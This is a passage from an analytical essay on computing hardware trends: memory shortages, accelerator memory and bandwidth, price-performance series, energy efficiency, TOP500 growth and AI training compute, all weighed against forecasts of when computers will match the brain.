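Higher prices have reversed the growth of PC memory. Mint's *PCs are getting less RAM for the first time* reports that average memory fell year on year for the first time in a survey of computers whose owners voluntarily submit their details through CPU-Z, a program that identifies hardware. The share of machines with 64 gigabytes dropped by 18%, while the share with 16 gigabytes rose by 13%. The survey attracts enthusiasts, so it doesn't represent all PCs, but manufacturers are cutting back on memory too.

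Laptops had only recently moved up to 16 gigabytes of memory. In 2024 Microsoft required that amount for its new AI-branded PCs, and Apple doubled the MacBook Air from 8 to 16 without raising its price. In 2026 Apple and Dell introduced models with 8. An Asus executive told investors in November that some of the company's cheaper PCs might go back to 8 because customers wouldn't accept further price rises. HP says memory makes up close to 40% of the cost of a PC's parts.

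In August 2025, Tom's Hardware's *32GB of RAM on track to become the new majority for gamers* extrapolated the trend in the survey of Steam users and projected that 32 gigabytes would become the most common amount of memory by the end of the year. It did take the lead, but 16 gigabytes was back in first place by the following March.

People in the industry disagree about how long the shortage will last. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the chief executive of SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, expected it to continue through 2030. Acer's chief executive thought such warnings were hype to protect memory makers' profits, and expected PC prices to fall in the second half of 2027 as Chinese factories add supply. Both have an obvious interest, since a memory maker gains if customers fear shortages and sign long contracts, while a PC maker wants customers to stop waiting and buy a computer.

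TrendForce's main forecast lies between these. It expects price rises to shrink during 2027 and contract prices to fall from early 2028, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*. If cloud companies cut their orders more sharply, prices could start falling in late 2027. TrendForce has no more stake in the outcome than any other forecaster, but its recent record is poor. In May 2026 it raised its estimate of that year's memory sales from $552 billion to $889 billion, according to its *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026).

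The shortage has made Buttazzo's date for PCs look worse, but it was already out of reach.

### Five million gigabytes in one installation

Unlike PCs, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has already reached Buttazzo's figure. It has 158,976 processors with 32 gigabytes of memory each, or about 5.1 million gigabytes in total. It had all its processors by late 2020, nine years before Buttazzo's date for PCs.

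That was still seven years later than Moravec's growth rate implies for the largest machines. From his trillion bytes in 1998 to Fugaku's total, memory grew about 48-fold per decade. This is close to the rate for PCs between 1985 and 2009, but memory in the largest machines kept growing at that rate for another decade because their owners were willing to buy more chips.

AI accelerators also have far more memory than PCs. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 16 gigabytes, the H100 of 2022 has 80, and Rubin, which began shipping in 2026, has 288, an 18-fold increase in ten years. A server with eight 200-gigabyte accelerators has about 1,600 gigabytes of HBM and another 3,000 of DDR5, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, while a typical server without accelerators has less than 1,000 in total. Nvidia's largest standard Rubin system fills a rack with 72 accelerators and has about 75,000 gigabytes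 of memory, of which 20,700 is HBM.

| Machine | Memory | Number needed for 5 million GB |
|---|---|---|
| PC with 16 GB | 16 GB | 312,500 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 62,500 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 17,400 |
| Server with eight accelerators | 4,600 GB | 1,090 |
| Rack with 72 Rubin accelerators | 75,000 GB | 67 |
| Fugaku | 5.1 million GB | 1 |
| LineShine nodes that ran CerebroSim | 10.6 million GB | less than half |
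| Largest AI data center, May 2026 | about 60 million GB of HBM | about a twelfth |

The last row is an estimate, because Epoch AI's figure of 760,000 H100-equivalents measures speed, not memory. If all the chips were H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, they would have 61 million gigabytes in total. Google's newer chip counts as 2.3 H100s and has 192 gigabytes, or 83 per H100-equivalent, so a different mix of chips wouldn't necessarily change the total much. The estimate would have to be more than twelve times too high for the site to fall short of Buttazzo's figure.

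The companies that build these sites can afford the memory. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for the newest HBM in 2027, which is $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, five million gigabytes would cost $120 million to $220 million, not including the processors.

But the shortage affects accelerators too. Nvidia is reportedly considering stacks of eight memory chips instead of twelve for its next model, Rubin Ultra. Each accelerator would have a third less memory, so the same supply of memory chips would be enough for 50% more accelerators. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

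### Moving the data

A computer also has to move data between its memory and its processors. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a processor can read from or write to its memory per second, has improved less than the speed of arithmetic.

| Nvidia accelerator | 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 trillion | 0.73 trillion | 29 |
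| H100 (2022) | 989 trillion | 3.35 trillion | 295 |

Arithmetic became 47 times faster in six years, while memory bandwidth grew only 4.6-fold. An H100 has to perform about 295 operations on each byte it fetches from memory, or some of its arithmetic units will sit idle. Multiplying two large tables of numbers can reach that ratio, because the chip uses each number many times. A program that uses each number only once is limited by memory bandwidth.

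The gap exists because arithmetic benefits more directly from extra transistors. Designers can add more arithmetic units, specialise them for one type of calculation, and use shorter numbers. But data from memory has to enter through connections around the edge of the chip, and a chip with twice the area has only about 1.4 times as much edge. Sending a bit between chips also uses more energy than moving it within one. HBM reduces the problem by placing stacks of memory close to the processor and connecting each stack with over a thousand data wires, compared with 64 for a PC's memory module.

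Rubin raised bandwidth to about 22 trillion bytes per second, 6.6 times that of the H100. Nvidia quotes 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for it with 4-bit numbers, about 25 times the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers. A 4-bit number takes half the space of an 8-bit one, so Rubin can fetch about 13 times as many numbers per second as the H100. By this measure, the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth is still widening, though more slowly.

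Simulating a brain depends heavily on memory bandwidth, because each signal at a synapse may need only one or two operations. Rubin can read its entire memory in 13 milliseconds, so a cluster with just enough of these chips to hold 5 million gigabytes could read every synapse about 76 times per second, close to the 100 updates per second in Bostrom's estimate.

That assumes the program reads the memory in order. Real spikes arrive at synapses scattered through memory, and DRAM delivers at least 32 bytes at a time, so fetching a single 4-byte synapse wastes seven-eighths of the bandwidth. As with CerebroSim, many spikes also have to travel between processors.

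## How much computing a dollar buys

Hall's forecast, like most forecasts of when computers will match the brain, extrapolates price-performance, or computing per dollar. On most measures, price-performance grew 300-fold per decade only from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. Forecasters who settled on that rate around 2000 were drawing on the fastest period of growth on record.

### How a price-performance series is made

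The economist William Nordhaus built the longest series of computing costs, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He collected speeds and prices for 253 ways of computing, from pencil and paper to the PCs of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80.

No single test covers all these machines, because an adding machine can't run a chess program. Nordhaus therefore linked several measures into one series. He used addition times for the oldest devices, formulas for early computers, and for recent ones benchmarks, which time a machine on a set of real programs.

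One of the formulas is Moravec's. It estimates how many bits of information a machine handles in one operation and divides by the time an average operation takes:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8).

With a memory size of 2²⁰ and 32-bit words, the numerator is 6 + 20 + 16 = 42 bits. If the machine adds in 1 microsecond and multiplies in 9, the weighted average is 2 microseconds, so its power is 21 million bits per second. Doubling the memory raises the numerator only to 43 bits, so the result depends mostly on speed.

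Joining measures this way could let errors build up. As a check, Nordhaus had a PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and found it 470 billion times faster than a person. His chained index gives a similar figure, 410 billion, but the check covers only simple arithmetic.

The choice of benchmark matters more. For 1992 to 2002, Nordhaus's index shows computing per dollar growing 490-fold per decade. WorldBench, a set of tests from the magazine PC World, gives 180-fold for the same years, on a somewhat different set of machines. Nordhaus also compared WorldBench with a rival benchmark on 30 identical PCs sold over eleven months. One showed performance per dollar improving by 27% a year and the other by 46%, and the publishers couldn't explain the difference.

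It is also hard to decide which price to use. In late 2005, a $218 Intel processor came inside an $809 Dell computer, and the other $591 paid for the disk drives, the case, the software and so on. The US government's price index for computers and peripherals covers all of that, and its adjustments for quality are based largely on a machine's parts rather than its measured speed. The index implies that a dollar bought only 6.5 times more per decade between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus's index implies 160 times more per decade over almost the same period.

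Some series use the cost per hour instead of the purchase price. Nordhaus charges 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and assumes 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $1,000 machine costs 10 cents an hour. Running it day and night would cut that to 2.3 cents. The assumed hours change the level of the series but not its growth, as long as people keep using their machines for the same number of hours each year.

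Rental prices also depend on competition. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) tracked what Amazon charged British customers for cloud computing, adjusted for the speed of the hardware. The price fell fastest around the time Microsoft entered the market, without any sudden improvement in chips.

Many recent data series use peak speeds, which are easy to look up but higher than most programs reach. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speeds for graphics processors. It counts only 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling.

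Adjusting for inflation makes little difference over a few years but a large one over a century. Epoch AI's figure for recent growth is 49% a year (54-fold per decade) with the adjustment and 45% (41-fold) without it. Nordhaus found that over the 156 years to 2006, the price of computing fell by a factor of 7 trillion relative to other prices and 73 trillion relative to wages.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's curves

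Most forecasts of when computers will match the brain rest on two curves from around 2000. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) plots how many million instructions per second $1,000 would buy, using about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. That number rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, or 6-fold per decade, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, or 32-fold per decade. Moravec gave a doubling time of two years for the decades after World War II, 18 months for the 1980s and 12 months for the late 1990s.

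The computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second for thirty years, because researchers' budgets shrank as fast as computing prices fell. Moravec recalls that AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s.

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 machines and found the same upward bend. By his account, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He fitted a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially:

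log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

For 1900 the right-hand side is −5, or one calculation per day or so. For 2000 it is 9.4, or 2.5 billion per second.

Kurzweil also offered a reason for the bend, which *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* sets out in equations. Suppose computing power V is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. Then both grow exponentially at a fixed rate. Now suppose the resources spent on computing, N, also grow exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to N × V. The solution is

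W = W₀ exp(k e^(ct)),

where k and c are constants. This is an exponential inside an exponential, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The model's weak point is its assumption that extra resources speed up progress without diminishing returns. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025. Price-performance grew more slowly over those years than it had in the 1990s, when the industry was much smaller. This doesn't refute the model, because buying chips is not the same as paying for research, but the model doesn't predict such a slowdown.

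The next table compares the two curves with Nordhaus's series. Nordhaus's factors come from the growth rates he fitted to each period, and Kurzweil's come from the formula above.

| Period | Moravec | Kurzweil's formula | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 32 | 23 | 91 |
| 1955–1965 | 32 | 34 | 70 |
| 1965–1975 | 32 | 54 | 38 |
| 1975–1985 | 32 to 100 | 90 | 9 |
| 1985–1995 | 100 to 1,000 | 160 | 1,700 |
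| 1995–2005 | 1,000 (data to 1997) | 315 | 440 (to 2006) |

Only Nordhaus finds more than 300-fold growth in a full decade of data. Moravec's data reach that rate only in the 1990s. Kurzweil's formula gives about 220-fold growth from 1990 to 2000, so no complete decade of the twentieth century exceeds 300-fold on his curve. The formula also implies a doubling time of about 15 months in the late 1990s, while he described it as one year.

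Nordhaus's figures depend heavily on where he divides the periods. He couldn't explain the slow growth of the 1970s. If we treat 1975 to 1995 as one period, his growth rates of 9-fold and 1,700-fold average about 120-fold per decade.

The three series also share data, so their agreement is weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) notes that much of Nordhaus's data came from Moravec, as did most of a later collection by the researchers Koh and Magee. AI Impacts suggested that somebody should check Moravec's numbers. Kurzweil's numbers are even harder to check. Muehlhauser and Rieber looked for the sources behind a later version of his chart and couldn't find them (*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, 2014).

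Some statistical evidence supports the bend. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six long series from Koh and Magee's collection and rejected steady exponential growth in all six. But the test would also reject it if growth had been slow before electronic computers and faster but steady afterwards. Nordhaus found such a break around 1944, with almost no fall in the cost of computing before it. One jump in the growth rate is no reason to expect growth to speed up again.

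Kurzweil defended his trend against one critic, Ilkka Tuomi, by comparing two computers he had used. The first, at MIT in 1967, ran at a quarter of a MIPS (million instructions per second) and cost several million dollars. The second, a then-recent machine, ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. If "several" means three and the second machine dates from about 2003, computing per dollar grew about 120-fold per decade after inflation, well short of 300-fold.

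### Growth since 2000

One series does show the 300-fold rate continuing. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's data to 2014 and concluded that instructions per second per dollar were still growing exponentially. AI Impacts read their chart as showing growth of 3.5 orders of magnitude in the first fourteen years of the century, which is 316-fold per decade. It also noticed an apparent sharp drop in the last few years of the data.

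Coyle and Hampton got much lower figures for ordinary processors. They used the SPEC benchmarks, which time real programs in two ways. A "speed" score measures how quickly a machine finishes one task, and a "rate" score measures how many tasks it completes in a given time, which fully counts the work of extra cores. The table converts their results to growth per decade in computing per dollar.

| SPEC test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
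|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number arithmetic, rate | 350 | 12 | 3.2 |
| Floating-point arithmetic, rate | 400 | 11 | 2.6 |
| Whole-number arithmetic, speed | 13 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Floating-point arithmetic, speed | 35 | 6.8 | 0.25 |
| Average | 89 | 7.9 | 1.4 |

Before 2005, the computing a dollar buys grew 300-fold per decade for many separate tasks, but far less for a single long task. The early figures are rough because they extrapolate from five years of data to a decade, and the 350 could plausibly be anything from 100 to 1,200. After 2005, every row is far below 300. In the last period, the price of single-task floating-point speed rose. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI demand and the pandemic chip shortage may have contributed.

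The two studies' results differ by more than a factor of ten for the same years and type of chip. SPEC's results seem the better guide, because they come from running programs rather than counting instructions. But SPEC mostly tests servers, so neither study perfectly records what ordinary buyers got.

Graphics processors kept improving for longer. Coyle and Hampton fitted Epoch AI's data on 470 of them and found growth per decade of 27-fold from 2006 to 2015 and 6.5-fold from 2015 to 2022. AI Impacts' rate for the cheapest hardware from 2011 to 2017 works out to 4- to 10-fold per decade. An analysis summarised by the electronics supplier ALLPCB gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for graphics processors made for machine learning, or 27-fold per decade.

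Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* also uses Epoch AI's data, but follows only the best value on sale. This rose from about 0.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022, again about 27-fold per decade. The best value in both years was a gaming card. All of these rates are far below "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, under which the performance of graphics processors doubles every 1.08 years. That would be about 600-fold per decade, before allowing for the higher prices of newer chips.

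In Epoch AI's newest series, which starts in 2023, computing per dollar grows at a rate of 54-fold per decade, with a 90% confidence interval of 22 to 160. The top of that interval is about half of 300.

Three years of data is a weak basis for a growth rate, and growth in those years was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Politics also affects how much computing a dollar buys. Chinese buyers spent up to $4.4 billion a quarter on the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy US export rules. They got about a third as much computing per dollar as H100 buyers.

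Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times the H100's performance per dollar on paper, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit.

| Series | Period | Factor per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, processors | 2000–2014 | 316 |
| Coyle and Hampton, processors, average | 2005–2015 | 8 |
| Coyle and Hampton, processors, average | 2015–2022 | 1.4 |
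| AI Impacts, cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | 4 to 10 |
| Coyle and Hampton, graphics processors | 2006–2015 | 27 |
| Coyle and Hampton, graphics processors | 2015–2022 | 6.5 |
| Ponce, best-value graphics processors | 2008–2022 | 27 |
| Epoch AI, average AI chip purchase | 2023–2025 | 54 |

### Shorter numbers and matrix circuits

Much of the recent improvement in AI chips comes from doing arithmetic with shorter numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number is accurate to about seven decimal digits and a 16-bit one to about three. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so chips store a shared scale factor with each small group of them. The circuits that multiply shorter numbers are much smaller, because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. The loss of accuracy does fairly little harm in neural networks, because they add up so many products that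 small errors tend to cancel.

Chip designers also added circuits that only multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. These multiplications make up most of a neural network's computation. Nvidia's version, the tensor core, multiplies two small matrices with a single instruction.

Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017 with the V100, a year after the P100. Between the plug-in card versions of the two chips, ordinary 32-bit speed rose 1.5-fold, while peak 16-bit speed rose 6-fold at the same power. Tensor cores therefore account for about a fourfold gain in one year.

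Epoch AI's data allow a longer comparison, between the P100 and the GB300 of 2025. Adjusted for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did at launch. The speeds below are Nvidia's peak figures, in trillions of operations per second, for the P100 card and for one graphics processor of a GB300. They exclude the speedup from a feature that doubles the advertised speed when half the numbers are zero.

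| Formats compared | P100 | GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Per dollar, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 9.3 | 80 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 16-bit | 18.7 | 2,500 | 134 | 24 | 35 |
| Operations weighted by bits (Epoch AI) | | | about 200 | 37 | 55 |
| 16-bit then, 4-bit now | 18.7 | 15,000 | 800 | 150 | 250 |
| 32-bit then, 4-bit now | 9.3 | 15,000 | 1,600 | 290 | 550 |

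The 800-fold gain in the fourth row is the product of three factors. Ordinary arithmetic became 8.6 times faster, matrix circuits added a factor of about 16, and moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers added a factor of 6. The last two are forms of specialisation, and together they account for more than two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In 64-bit arithmetic, the newer chip is slower than the old one.

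Only the last row exceeds 300-fold per decade, and it compares two very different operations. Still, many developers did run their networks in 32-bit arithmetic in 2016, and some now run them in 4-bit, so in theory they gained at roughly that rate. They can't repeat that gain, because four bits can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit.

The 32-bit row also shows why data such as Our World in Data's need careful reading. Data-center chips have hardly improved in 32-bit performance per dollar, because their designers put the extra transistors into matrix circuits. The rise in Ponce's chart comes from gaming cards, which sell for around $1,000.

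A fair comparison with the brain uses the number format that the machine's task requires. If a synapse holds about 4.7 bits, as Bartol and colleagues estimated, storing its strength as a 32-bit number is wasteful, and 8-bit or even 4-bit arithmetic may be enough. A detailed simulation of a neuron's electrical currents needs more bits per number, because rounding errors build up over millions of small steps.

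### Operations per joule

A computer's energy efficiency is the number of operations it performs per joule, or operations per second per watt. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that this efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009, or roughly 80-fold per decade. Koomey later estimated that the doubling time since 2000 was about 2.6 years, or 14-fold per decade. The end of Dennard scaling explains much of the slowdown.

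AI accelerators have done better than that, but mainly because they added matrix circuits and use numbers with fewer bits. The figures below use the server versions of Nvidia's chips and their maximum rated power.

| Accelerator | Power | 16-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 300 watts | 0.07 trillion |
| V100 (2017) | 300 watts | 0.42 trillion |
| A100 (2020) | 400 watts | 0.78 trillion |
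| H100 (2022) | 700 watts | 1.4 trillion |
| GB300 (2025) | 1,400 watts | 1.8 trillion |

From the P100 to the GB300, energy efficiency grew 25-fold in nine years, or 36-fold per decade. It rose almost 6-fold in the first year, when tensor cores arrived. From the V100 onwards, it grew only about 6-fold per decade. The GB300 is much faster than the H100 largely because it uses twice the power. With 4-bit numbers, the GB300 reaches 10.7 trillion operations per joule, six times its 16-bit figure.

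Electricity has little effect on price-performance so far. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 costs about $42,000. Running it at full power for a year uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost roughly $1,000 at 8 cents each, not counting cooling or the rest of the server.

The brain's estimated efficiency depends on which estimate of its computing speed one accepts. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain performs 50 trillion operations per joule, about five times the GB300's peak with 4-bit numbers and 28 times its peak with 16-bit numbers. At Hall's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, both ratios are ten times as large.

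## How fast the largest machines have grown

For about twenty years, the speed of the fastest listed supercomputer grew more than 300-fold per decade. Since 2013 it has grown about 25-fold per decade. AI machines, most of which aren't on the list, have grown much faster than that, mainly because their owners have spent far more on them.

TOP500 has always used the same benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), which measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The table shows the fastest machine on the November list in selected years.

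| Year | Fastest machine | Speed, trillion FLOP/s | Growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel, Japan | 0.124 | |
| 1996 | CP-PACS, Japan | 0.368 | |
| 2000 | ASCI White, US | 4.9 | |
| 2003 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 35.9 | 290-fold |
| 2005 | Blue Gene/L, US | 281 | 1,650-fold |
| 2010 | Tianhe-1A, China | 2,570 | 520-fold |
| 2013 | Tianhe-2, China | 33,900 | 940-fold |
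| 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight, China | 93,000 | 330-fold |
| 2020 | Fugaku, Japan | 442,000 | 170-fold |
| 2022 | Frontier, US | 1.10 million | 63-fold |
| 2024 | El Capitan, US | 1.74 million | 51-fold |
| 2026 | LineShine, China | 2.20 million | 24-fold |

Growth exceeded 300-fold in every ten-year period ending between 2004 and 2014, and again in the one ending in 2016. It has been below 300-fold in every period since.

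The ten-year growth figures vary widely because a single large purchase often sets a new record. Tianhe-2 led the list for three years without getting any faster, so growth was only 120-fold over the decade ending in 2015 but 330-fold over the decade ending in 2016. Rates measured over longer periods depend less on any single machine. The record grew about 520-fold per decade from 1993 to 2013 and about 25-fold per decade from 2013 to 2026.

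*Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites a much lower long-run rate, 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. That can't be right for the fastest machine, because it would mean 48,000-fold growth over the 29 years, and the list shows 7 million-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

### Why the list slowed down

Growth slowed across the list as a whole before it slowed among the largest machines. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling, which had let each processor run faster without running hotter.

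The fastest machines kept up the old pace for another five years by adding processors. In 1993 they had between about 100 and 1,000 processors, while Tianhe-2, twenty years later, had 3.1 million processor cores, at least a 3,000-fold increase. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, only 4.4 times as many as Tianhe-2 had thirteen years earlier. Some cores do far more work than others, but that can't explain such a large difference in growth.

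Tianhe-2 needed 24 megawatts (MW), and LineShine uses 42, according to Tom's Hardware. Speed therefore rose 65-fold for less than twice the power, and nearly all of the improvement came from better hardware. El Capitan, in second place, uses only 30 MW.

In November 2020, TOP500 (2020) described a "flattening performance growth curve". The combined speed of all 500 machines was then 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Six years later it is 19.57 × 10¹⁸, an eightfold increase, or 32-fold per decade. Most of this growth has been near the top of the list, since the speed needed to get onto it only doubled over the same period, from 1.32 to 2.86 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

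HPL is also an unusually favorable test for these machines. LineShine reached 80% of its theoretical peak on HPL, according to its TOP500 entry, because solving dense equations reuses each number many times. A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), spends much more of its time fetching data from memory, and LineShine runs it at only 1% of its HPL speed. Between 2020 and 2026, the HPCG record rose 1.4-fold, from 16 × 10¹⁵ to 22 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while the HPL record grew fivefold. Fugaku, the 2020 leader, was unusually good at HPCG, so this comparison somewhat understates progress. But simulating a brain also requires fetching a lot of data from memory, so the HPL record probably overstates recent progress for that purpose.

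### Machines missing from the list

Some of the slowdown could be an illusion, because owners choose whether to submit their machines. China had 212 machines on the list in November 2020 and 18 in November 2026, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). China seems very unlikely to have shut down most of its supercomputers without replacing them.

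But to restore the old growth rate, a hidden machine would have to reach about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 300 times the top speed in 2016. Such a machine would be thirteen times as fast as LineShine and faster than all 500 listed machines combined.

AI companies also submit few of their machines. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that 27 systems joined the list in November 2026, the fewest ever. The list's compilers think that growth has "shifted toward AI factories" (quoted in ITPro) and that memory and other parts have become hard for other buyers to get.

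We can estimate where one of these AI machines would have ranked by comparing it with Microsoft's Eagle, which is on the list. Eagle has 14,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a score of 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 3.9 × 10¹³ per chip. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, had 200,000 H100s and similar chips by March 2025. At Eagle's speed per chip, it would have scored about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than four times the score of the official leader at the time.

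Even with AI machines such as Colossus on the list, the record for 64-bit arithmetic would have grown only 230-fold in the decade to 2025, less than the 300-fold in question. That figure is generous, because it assumes 200,000 chips would work together as efficiently as 14,400.

### Growth of AI machines

The figures are very different for the shorter number formats that AI uses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers about 500 machines that were running between 2019 and early 2025. Its growth rates come from trends fitted to the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest by peak 16-bit speed when they started up.

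| Quantity, for leading AI machines | Growth per year | Growth per decade at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.5-fold | 9,500-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 110-fold |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold | 110-fold |
| Power use | 2.0-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9-fold | 610-fold |
| Speed per watt | 1.34-fold | 19-fold |

The decade column extrapolates from six years of data. The study also covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, since many companies don't disclose what they have. Company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and government and university machines grew 1.9-fold.

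The rate depends on whether one follows the top ten or only the record holder. In January 2019 the fastest AI machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Summit also led the TOP500 list. In March 2025 the fastest was Colossus, which was 57 times as fast as Summit. The record therefore grew 1.9-fold a year, or about 700-fold per decade. The top ten grew much faster, at 9,500-fold per decade, because Summit was unusually fast for its time and the rest of the top ten started further behind. Both rates are above 300-fold. (A footnote in the study gives Summit ten times its actual speed, apparently by mistake.)

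### How much of the growth is money

Summit and Colossus are a convenient pair for working out where the growth came from.

| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7.2-fold |
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip, FLOP/s | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 7.9-fold |
| Total speed, FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57-fold |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23-fold |
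| Hardware cost in 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 35-fold |

Higher spending accounts for 88% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Colossus is 57 times as fast for 35 times the money, so a dollar buys only 1.6 times as much speed as it did six years earlier. Better chips appear to account for half the growth in the first two rows, which multiply to give the third, but the newer chips also cost more and use more power.

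That percentage is uncertain because the estimated cost of Colossus could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and governments often get large discounts on machines like Summit. If Colossus cost a third of the estimate, spending would still account for about 60%.

The fitted trends lead to the same conclusion. Speed grew 2.5-fold a year and cost grew 1.9-fold, so speed per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, or 16-fold per decade. Hall forecast 300-fold growth per decade for computers at a fixed price, so the comparable figure is 16-fold. The 9,500-fold growth in speed per decade also reflects a 600-fold increase in spending.

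### Training compute

The total computation used to train an AI model has grown faster than the machines themselves. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. At that rate, it would grow almost 10 million-fold in a decade. Epoch AI's uncertainty range of four- to sixfold a year would give 1 million- to 60 million-fold.

Part of the difference comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that the time leading models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run uses

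20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A year later, at the average growth rates, the developer has 32,000 chips, each sustaining 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and trains for 84 days. The new run uses 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 3.6 times as much as the earlier run. More chips and faster chips each contribute a factor of 1.6, and the longer run contributes a factor of 1.4.

That still leaves a gap between 3.6-fold and fivefold. The speed of company machines has grown faster than the average, about threefold a year in the fastest number format each chip offers. Multiplied by the 1.4-fold growth in duration, that gives 4.2-fold. Developers could also use a larger share of the machines they already had. Between 2019 and early 2025, the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training run required.

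Longer training runs can't keep adding to growth for long. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months makes little sense, since a developer who waited for better hardware would get further. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training, although its yearly rates since 2020 imply closer to a fifth.

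A longer run isn't a technical improvement either, since using a machine for longer costs more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Compute has grown fivefold a year, so the computation bought per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold a year.

| Series | Total growth per decade | From spending | From more computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI machines, 2019–2025 | 9,500-fold | 610-fold | 16-fold |
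| Training of leading language models since 2020 | 10 million-fold | 280,000-fold | 35-fold |

The total is the product of the two right-hand columns. The technology column is close to the price-performance figures for graphics processors since 2006, which mostly lie between 6- and 55-fold per decade.

### The largest sites in 2026

The largest AI site in November 2026 was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The largest in August 2024 had the capacity of 80,000, so the record grew 19-fold in 27 months, doubling about every six and a half months.

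Growth would slow with the next known record. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would mean the record had doubled about every eleven months. At the rate since 2024, it would be more than 6 million by then. Someone may still announce a larger site, but gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so there isn't much time to start one from scratch.

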